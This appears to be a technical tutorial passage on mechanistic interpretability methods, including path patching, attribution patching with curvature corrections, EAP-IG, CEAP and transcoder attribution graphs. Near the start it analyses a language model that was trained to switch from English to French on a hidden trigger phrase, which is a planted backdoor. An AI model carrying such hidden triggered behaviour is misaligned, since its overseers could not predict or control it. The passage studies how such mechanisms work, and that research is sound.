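*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a sweep on Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. Its developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a particular sequence of three Latin words, which the tokenizer splits into nine tokens. The metric was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens.

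For the comparison run, the researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise. They then restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, using values from the run that contained the trigger. The recovered share of the gap between the two runs rose along an S-shaped curve between layers 3 and 7. Restoring all nine trigger positions recovered about 100% of the gap from the first layer, which confirmed that the information was present at those positions from the start and only had to reach the last position.

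The transfer of information to the last position was complete well before layer 28. At that layer, replacing the residual stream at any of the first eight trigger tokens with values from the noised run had little effect on the output. Replacing it at the ninth, which was also the last position in the prompt, eliminated the preference for French.

The start of the transfer is less certain than its end. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the gap when common English words had replaced the trigger, but only 1% when noise had. Kulumba and colleagues think the noise left so little usable information at the other trigger positions that heads in layers 4 to 7 could not finish combining the words. From layer 7 onwards, the two kinds of replacement gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other.

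### Which heads moved it

Once the layers are known, the search can narrow to the heads inside them. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest recovered 2–3% of the gap, and the top ten together recovered 20–25%. When they put the nine trigger tokens in random order, every head's effect was close to zero, so these small effects seem to come from the trigger. But no single head was responsible for moving the signal in this model.

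A head like H1, which accounts for half the gap, is therefore a convenient simplification. Early evidence on verb agreement was especially messy. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) switched the subject between singular and plural and measured how much of the effect on the verb passed through each head. Heads in the upper-middle layers had the largest effects, both positive and negative, but the effects followed no consistent trend across sentence structures. For most structures they added up to almost zero, and the paper suggests they may be noise.

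*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes some heads that attend strongly from the verb's position to the subject, and others that respond to "and" in compound subjects. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines whether different languages rely on the same heads. The researchers patched heads one by one on pairs of prompts that differed only in the subject pronoun, mapped the effects by layer and head for each language, and then correlated the maps.

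A sweep over many heads is likely to find a few with large effects by chance. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, guarded against this by using separate sets of prompt pairs. It ranked all 1,152 heads on one set, then patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on together on a second set to decide how many to keep. It tested the chosen heads only once on a third set. As a control, it swapped each chosen head for a random one from the same layer.

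Someone explaining a single output has only one anomalous prompt, but close variants that produce the same error, such as "The keys to the drawer", can serve as the other sets. Testing each head takes one run per pair of prompts, so researchers often use gradient estimates to shorten the list of heads first.

### Path patching

H1's 50% includes all the downstream effects of its output. H1 might have raised the score of "is" directly, or it might have changed what a later head did. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives this ambiguity as the reason to follow ordinary patching with path patching, which measures a component's effect along one chosen route.

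Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique. To measure how much of H1's effect passes through a later head, H2, it takes four runs:

1. Run the comparison prompt and save the output of H1.
2. Run the anomalous prompt and save the outputs of all the heads.
3. Run the anomalous prompt again with H1's output from the comparison run. Freeze every other head at its output from run 2, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the query, key or value that H2 would compute from its changed input.
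4. Run the anomalous prompt once more with H1 back to normal and nothing frozen. Give H2 the query, key or value saved in run 3, let everything after H2 recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the heads in run 3 isolates the route. If they could respond to the change in H1, some of the effect of that change would reach H2 through them. In run 4, only H2 receives the change, so any shift in the output must have passed through H2.

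To measure H1's direct route to the output, one treats the final residual stream as the receiver and reads the logits at the end of run 3. The route is direct in that it passes through no other attention head, but it may pass through later MLPs, because Wang and colleagues recompute those.

In the cabinet example, suppose the route through H2 moves the logit difference from +0.8 to −0.4, and the direct route moves it from +0.8 to +0.4.

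| Patch | Logit difference afterwards | Change | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of H1's output | −0.8 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Only the route through H2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 37.5% |
| Only the direct route | +0.4 | 0.4 | 12.5% |

The two routes add up to H1's total effect only because the example assumes they do. In a real model, H1 could also act through a third head, and H2's influence could depend on what H1 wrote directly to the residual stream. The researcher should therefore measure the total effect separately and see how much of it the two routes leave unexplained.

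An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that such effects can be nearly additive. In the sentences about John and Mary, a group of heads in GPT-2 small sends two signals about the repeated name, one for the name itself and one for its position. The logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.55. Reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. Reversing both gave −3.16, close to the −2.77 expected if the two effects simply added.

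According to Heimersheim and Nanda, path patching also distinguishes between two structures that look identical in ordinary patching. H1 might affect the output only through H2, or it might affect the output directly while H2 reads the same signal and strengthens or weakens it. The numbers above indicate that H1 has some direct effect but acts mainly through H2.

Wang and colleagues used the technique to work backwards from the output. They measured the effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads through its direct route to the logits, averaged over many sentences, and found the three name movers and the two heads that work against the correct name. They then found four heads that affected the name movers' queries. Patching the routes from all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards the repeated name. After several more steps, they had a circuit of 26 heads.

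Searching manually like this takes a lot of work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) criticises it because it depends on which components the researcher chooses to test and doesn't scale to the thousands of connections in even a moderately sized model.

### What a head attends to and what it copies

For the final step of a route there is a cheaper measurement, called direct logit attribution. It takes a single component's output $c_k$ at the last position and calculates how much it adds to the logit difference:

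$$\mathrm{DLA}_k = \frac{c_k \cdot (w_{\text{is}} - w_{\text{are}})}{s}$$

Here $w_{\text{is}}$ and $w_{\text{are}}$ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, and $s$ is the factor by which the final normalisation step divided the vector in this run. (Some models centre the vector or rescale its entries as well, which the calculation has to include.)

The method needs only the anomalous run, so it can reveal contributions that patching misses. For example, it would give a score of +1.2 to the MLP that favors "is" on every prompt of this kind.

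It leaves out any influence that passes through later components. Most of H1's effect goes through H2, so H1 would get a small score, and H2's score would include the effect of information that H1 had supplied. A large score also doesn't show that the contribution is related to the anomaly. Showing that requires checking the score against the one from the comparison run. If H1 contributed +0.6 after "cabinet" and +0.2 after "cabinets", the difference of 0.4 would match the effect of its direct route, provided that no later MLP responded to H1.

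Attention patterns show which positions a head reads from, but not what it writes to the residual stream. The head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices determine what it writes. A head that attends strongly to "keys" may be passing on the fact that the noun is plural, or something irrelevant to the verb.

Wang and colleagues found that the name movers attend mostly to the correct name. To test whether these heads also copy what they attend to, they took the representation of a name from an early layer, passed it through each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into token scores. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

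The two heads that work against the correct name attend to names in the same way as the three that support it, but their output has the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of that output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time. Someone looking only at attention patterns would have put all five heads in one group. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* relies on attention patterns to classify heads, so the same caution applies to its classification, which the paper itself presents as inconclusive.

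Patching can also separate the two parts. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* recalculated one head's attention to an image using keys from another run, but kept the head's values unchanged. This changes where the head attends without changing what it would read there. The same patch on H2 would show whether the error comes from attending to the wrong noun. In the short cabinet prompt, the values at "keys" are identical in both runs, so if H2 passes on less information about "keys" after "cabinet", it must be attending to "keys" less.

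### Tracing one prompt in a single run

All the patching experiments so far need a comparison prompt, and some anomalies have no good one. Two methods from 2026 trace the computation on a single prompt by decomposing one ordinary run of the model.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present ACC++, which explains why each head attended where it did. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one where it writes ($x_d$) and the one it reads from ($x_s$). Multiplying the head's query and key matrices gives a single matrix $\Omega$, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this into separate channels:

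$$\text{score} = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

In each channel, the score is high if $x_d$ contains the direction $u_k$ and $x_s$ contains the matching direction $v_k$. The channel's strength is $\sigma_k$. Since the residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, we can calculate how much each component contributed through each channel. Franco and colleagues call this contribution a signal.

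ACC++ removes the signals from the attention calculation one by one, starting with the one that has the largest estimated effect on the attention weight. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold of about 1.5 to 2.5 times what the position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The removed signals become the connections in the circuit. The procedure starts from the components that directly affect the chosen logits and repeats for each earlier head it reaches.

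The table gives average results for the sentences about John and Mary. A signal counts as interpretable if a language model could write a short description of it that reliably fit texts where the signal was strong better than it fit random texts.

| Model | Components in the circuit | Connections | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 50% |
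| Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 31% |

These circuits are much smaller than those from the method's predecessor, ACC, which gave 688 components and 7,086 connections for Gemma.

Tracing prompts individually also revealed differences that an average would hide. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came before or after the other name in the first clause. One head that copies the name to the output appeared in both groups but received different signals. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure. Pythia-160M's circuits were instead grouped by the wording of the sentence. In the multilingual model mGPT, the same heads did the task in four languages, but some of the signals were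 specific to one language.

The removal test shows only that a head's attention would change, which doesn't guarantee that the prediction would. Franco and colleagues therefore also removed or amplified the selected signals in running models. This changed performance on the name task substantially, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The edits barely altered the residual stream, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results.

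This is good evidence that the signals matter for the task, but it doesn't verify every connection in the circuit for one prompt. The circuit comparison used only prompts that the models answered correctly, so it's still unclear how well the method traces errors. In the cabinet example, if an MLP had converted "cabinet" into the signal that misdirected H2, ACC++ could identify the MLP but not what caused it to write that signal.

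The other method, UNPACK, does trace through MLPs. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) treats both heads and MLPs as lookups, in which a selection step determines how much of each available value to add to the residual stream. UNPACK begins with direct logit attribution, which can use the difference between two tokens' logits. It then divides each component's credit among the positions or neurons it drew on, and divides those shares among the earlier components that influenced the selection. It repeats this until all the credit has reached the input tokens. UNPACK outputs a score for every token and a list of routes, each marked with whether it passed through a head's query, key or value.

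In GPT-2 small, the best version gave the correct name the most credit in 97 of 100 sentences of the John and Mary type. It did so in 76 sentences for Pythia-160M and in all 100 for four larger Pythia models, which have 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Versions that followed only the keys did far worse, succeeding in at most 21 sentences in GPT-2 small.

Crediting the name the model outputs is a fairly easy test, so Chen and colleagues added a harder one by tracing support for the wrong name, which occurs twice in the sentence. In GPT-2 small, the first occurrence received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. This fits the circuit Wang and colleagues had found, in which the second occurrence triggers suppression of that name. The first occurrence also got more credit than the second in all five Pythia models.

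The scores depend on some conventions, however. The best version divides credit equally among queries, keys and values, though nothing in the model requires equal shares. Another convention handles contributions that nearly cancel. If one component contributes +5 and another −4.9, dividing each by their sum of 0.1 gives shares of 50 and −49, which would far outweigh all the others. UNPACK prevents this by never letting the divisor fall below 80% of the contributions' total size, here 7.92, so the shares become 0.63 and −0.62. Without a limit, in a test on ten prompts, the second occurrence of the wrong name got more credit than the first, which reverses the main finding. The result was stable with limits of 60% or more. Near-cancellation may be common in anomalous predictions like the cabinet error, where "keys" and "cabinet" push in opposite directions.

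Chen and colleagues checked part of the method by intervention. In the Pythia models, they removed individual components' outputs from the inputs to later heads or MLPs and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between this damage and UNPACK's component scores averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for effects on heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for effects on MLPs. However, these scores are averages over a thousand sentences.

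UNPACK checked its routes for individual prompts only by comparing them with the circuit already known for GPT-2 small, not by intervening on them. It recovered all three of the connections it looked for, each in at least 95% of traces, but the search was filtered using prior knowledge of whether to look among the queries, keys or values. Without that filter, MLPs and early heads can rank highly simply because many routes pass through them. Nobody has this knowledge for an unexplained anomaly, so a route such as "cabinet" to H1 to H2 is best treated as a candidate for path patching.

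## When can a gradient estimate stand in for an intervention?

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every value it tests. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each head at every position of a 50-token prompt takes 51,200 patched runs for a single comparison. Models have far more neurons than heads. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron values in a 70-billion-parameter model processing 1,024 tokens.

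Researchers can test attention heads directly by patching in two stages. Patching each head at all 50 positions at once takes 1,024 runs, and patching the ten most important heads one position at a time takes another 500. This could miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel out. There are usually too many neurons, features and connections between components to test even this way, so researchers estimate their effects from gradients.

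### Thousands of patches in one backward pass

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, computes this rate for every internal value. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used these gradients to approximate activation patching. The estimated effect of patching a component is its gradient multiplied by the difference between its values in the two runs.

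This follows from a Taylor expansion. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference in the anomalous run as a function of one component's output $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that turns $a$ into its value from the comparison run. Then

$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta)-M(a)}_{\text{exact patching}} \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \;+\; \text{remainder}$$

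The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with $a$. Attribution patching drops everything after the first term, so it is accurate when $M$ is nearly linear between $a$ and $a+\delta$.

Computing all the estimates for one pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimated that, for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

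In the cabinet example, patching H1 lowered the logit difference by 1.6, or 50% of the gap. If the gradient estimate were a fall of 1.0, H1 would still look important, but it would appear to account for only 31% of the gap.

Nanda tested the method on the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small. It approximated patching well for the outputs of heads and their queries, keys and values, but badly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream, where a patch makes a much larger change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, with a median error of 4% for heads and 45% for the residual stream. For neurons, the error was 35% when they patched the input to the neuron's nonlinear function and 4% when they patched its output.

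### Why one prompt is harder

Suppose the estimate for some head is 0.5 too high on half of all prompts and 0.5 too low on the rest. These errors cancel in an average over many prompts, but someone explaining one surprising token has only one estimate, which is off by 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues describe a failure that averaging over prompt pairs does reduce. A component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later components. If the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is +0.2. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives −1.98, which shrinks the total to +0.02 and makes the component look irrelevant. Averaging helps because this near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts. For single pairs, they recommend repeating the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging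 the absolute values. Blocking a layer on the indirect route stops the two effects from cancelling.

But averaging doesn't remove every error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's error often has the same sign across prompts for the same task.

### Two errors worked by hand

If $M(a) = a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The gradient at the starting point is 2 and the change in $a$ is 2, so attribution patching gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, which equals the error in the estimate.

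Now take $M(a) = \max(0, a-1)$, which is zero up to $a = 1$ and then rises with a slope of 1. Patching $a$ from 0 to 3 has a true effect of 2. At $a = 0$, the gradient and the second derivative are both 0, so both estimates are 0. Finding the effect requires looking further along the path. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so its average is $\tfrac{2}{3}$, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives the correct answer, 2.

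Attention can behave like the second function. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its query hardly affects the weights, but replacing the whole query may shift them to other tokens. Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked far too low, apparently for this reason. They correct for it by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

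### Correcting for curvature

The first function suggests a general correction, adding the second-order term. Approximating that term for a neuron using only the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function takes little compute, but Zhang and Wang showed that it fails. The curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, depending on the model, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Corrections that used local curvature had errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch.

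Zhang and Wang therefore compute the term for the whole network. Writing out $H$ would be impractical, but differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ without it. On Pythia-410M, attribution patching took about 2.8 times as long with this term as without it. For large patches, they split the change into several smaller steps and apply the correction at each one.

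The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects across heads. "Names" means the sentences about John and Mary, with one name swapped. "Facts" means factual prompts with one token replaced by a random one.

| Model | Task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
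| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the name task, the five-step correction removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. The patches in that model were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. On the factual prompts, even five steps left errors of 41% to 57%, which are far too large for an explanation to rely on.

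The second-order term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares its size with that of the gradient estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|}$$

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is safe, and a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate, as with $a^2$. If the second-order term for H1 were a further fall of 0.5, H1's score would be 0.5 and its corrected estimate would be 1.5, close to the true value of 1.6.

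One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, low enough for most researchers to overlook it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

Their workflow screens all components with gradients, flags those whose score exceeds a threshold, and corrects only the flagged ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score also depends only on curvature at the starting point. If $\max(0, a-1)$ had a slight constant slope before the bend, its score there would be 0, although the estimate would miss nearly the whole effect.

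In GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged heads achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score already contains the correction term, so applying the one-step correction takes no extra computation once the score is known. For a single prompt, the flags are more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

The second worked example needs integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two runs. One version moves only one head's output at a time. With enough points, this gives the head's exact effect, but using ten points for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Patching each head in turn gives the exact effects with only 1,024 forward passes.

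Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made the idea affordable by moving everything at once. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores the connections between components. It blends the two prompts' embeddings in different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

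$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the anomalous and comparison runs, $h_v$ is the input to $v$, and $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts' embeddings. Five blends were enough in their tests, which makes the method about five times as expensive as plain attribution patching, however many connections there are. It also works with KL divergence. Plain attribution patching doesn't, because that metric has zero gradient at the unpatched run.

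EAP-IG improves the circuit as a whole, but its estimates for individual connections are not consistently more accurate than plain gradient scores. Hanna and colleagues tested both methods in GPT-2 small on six tasks. On verb agreement after phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet", plain gradient scores gave completely unfaithful circuits until they included 1,000 connections, partly because the scores were too low for the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On the name task, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from exact patching soon passed 0.8. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is mainly better at identifying the few connections that matter most.

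EAP-IG gives every blend the same weight, even though an activation may hardly move between some blends and jump between others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this with CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation actually moved in that step. If $a^k$ is the activation at blend $k$ of $K$, and $g^k$ the gradient there, the two scores are

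$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\quad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose the activation $a$ in $\max(0, a-1)$ rises from 0 to 3 along $a = 3t^2$, slowly at first, as the blend $t$ goes from 0 to 1. It passes the bend at $t \approx 0.58$, so the gradient is 1 for only the last 42% of the blends. With many blends, EAP-IG gives $3 \times 0.42 \approx 1.27$, while CEAP gives the true effect of 2. Now add a second component that raises the output steadily by 1.5. Both methods score it correctly, but EAP-IG ranks it above the first component, which has the larger effect.

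Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's measure always ranks components in the right order, while EAP-IG's can misrank them. They call CEAP's property additive order preservation. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as stable when the prompts were resampled.

The theorem doesn't cover components that depend on one another. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both 1 in the anomalous run and 0 in the comparison run. Patching either one alone removes the whole output, so each has an effect of 1. EAP-IG and CEAP move both activations together and give each a score of one half. If the cabinet error occurs only when two heads fail at once, both methods would understate the effect of correcting either head.

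### Screening first, patching second

The amount of exact patching needed depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues worked on single prompts and allowed 256 exact measurements per layer. They used some to measure a representative sample of neurons, and added the sample's median error to every untested estimate. They used the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. Compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates, this method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. In Gemma, however, both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Checking the largest estimates is therefore a reasonable way to find the main components, while the correction mostly improves the many small estimates.

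Exact checks remove false positives, but they can't find a component that screening ranked too low to check. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the results with and without each component. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still missing. A precaution that takes less compute is to add components with high reliability scores to the shortlist, even if their estimated effects are small.

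For a single surprising prediction, the rule is to use gradients to choose which components to test, then run the actual patch on every component the explanation names. Each component takes one run, so confirming a shortlist of 20 heads takes 20 runs, while a full sweep takes 51,200.

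## What does an attribution graph show about a single prediction?

An attribution graph offers an account of what information head H1 wrote and how the MLPs used it. Patching can show that H1 accounts for half of the cabinet error, but not these details. The graph breaks one forward pass into features, most of which a person can label from the texts that activate them, and shows how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They build the graph from a substitute for the model, so it can misrepresent the original in ways that a direct patch can't.

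### Replacing neurons with features

The obvious units for interpreting an MLP are its neurons, the entries of the expanded vector in the middle of the layer, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, it found three neurons with mixed meanings and none dedicated to red. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several. Attention heads are also hard to label because one head may do unrelated jobs in different texts.

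A transcoder is a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It is much wider than the layer, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of its units, called features, at zero on any given token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found their features at least as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), an older tool that reconstructs the activations it receives. Unlike an SAE, which describes what a layer represents at one point, a transcoder can take the MLP's place in the computation.

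Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that the MLP reads, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent all of these steps, which shortens paths through the graph. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each cover one layer.

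Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes more compute than any other step. They estimate about 210 hours on an H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open training library, produced a transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s.

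### Matching the model on one prompt

The simplest substitute model replaces every MLP with a transcoder trained to imitate it. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that this replacement had the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts, a figure Barez and colleagues still gave in November 2026. The match can be much closer on narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports agreement on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using the study's own prompts. The 50% figure is also weak evidence about anomalous predictions, because the test included only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly.

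The substitute model often predicts a different token from the original, so we can't use it on its own to explain this prediction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record, at every layer and position, the difference between the MLP's output and the substitute's approximation of it. They add these differences to the substitute as constants, called error nodes. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run.

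On the cabinet prompt, the local model would give exactly the original logit difference of +0.8. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoders are good, since it would be just as exact if they captured nothing.

Freezing makes the remaining interactions linear. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, so the direct contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is a simple product:

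$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The activation $a_s$ measures how strongly the source is active. The effective weight $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. This weight sums all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but excludes routes through other features, which have their own edges. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, which add up to the target's value before the threshold.

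Suppose the graph for "The keys to the cabinet" has only three edges into the output:

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Contribution to "is" minus "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Singular noun nearby" feature | 4.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| "Plural subject" feature | 3.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Error node | – | – | +0.3 |
| Total | | | +0.8 |

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows a graph for nearly the same sentence, "The keys on the cabinet", in Gemma-2 2B. One feature in the graph seems to respond to the ends of plural subjects. The paper's open library computes such graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, given suitable transcoders, and can also change features in the running model. The Neuronpedia website lets people use it without programming for two small models.

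### What the unexplained 0.3 means

The error node is the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder didn't reproduce. It is real activity in the original model, but it has no label and no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

In the example, the labelled features alone contribute +0.5, which is enough to favor "is". The error strengthens that preference but isn't needed to produce it. If the features had added up to −0.1 and the error had contributed +0.9, the graph would not have explained the mistake, however convincing its labels were.

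Each layer and position has its own error node, so a total of +0.3 could also be the sum of large contributions that partly cancel, such as +1.5 from one node and −1.2 from another. The error nodes are worth examining separately and comparing with those in the "cabinets" run. If the errors add 0.3 there too, they help explain why the score is +0.8 but not why changing the noun shifts it by 3.2. An error node is a vector of activations, so a researcher can patch it between the two runs even without knowing what it represents.

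Errors can also enter further upstream. If "singular noun nearby" gets most of its input from error nodes, the graph shows that this feature pushed towards "is" but not what activated it. Ameisen and colleagues found an extreme case when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the text. Transcoders tend to do worse on unusual text, where many surprising predictions occur.

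### Starting from the difference

By default, circuit-tracer starts from the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten tokens or 95% of the probability, whichever comes first. For an anomaly, the output node should instead be the surprising token's logit minus the foil's logit, which the library also supports.

Suppose a "verb comes next" feature adds 5.0 each to the scores of "is" and "are". It would have the largest edge in a graph for "is" alone, and the researcher would probably end up explaining why the model chose a verb. Its edge is zero in a graph for the difference between the two scores.

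Adding the logits would be worse. If "singular noun nearby" raises "is" by 0.6 and lowers "are" by 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to the difference but nothing to the sum. Some published graphs start from the sum of the top five tokens' logits. If both verbs are among the five, such a graph could omit this feature, even though it is the most important one in the example.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. With these shares in a matrix $A$, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

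$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

They then keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. In the cabinet graph, the absolute values of the three contributions add up to 2.2, so their shares are about 55%, 32% and 14%. Because the shares use absolute values, "plural subject" counts as an influence even though it worked against the error.

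The pruning threshold affects how much of the explanation remains in the graph. For a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues kept 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at the default of 80%, and 27 at 70%. The completeness score, explained below, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58.

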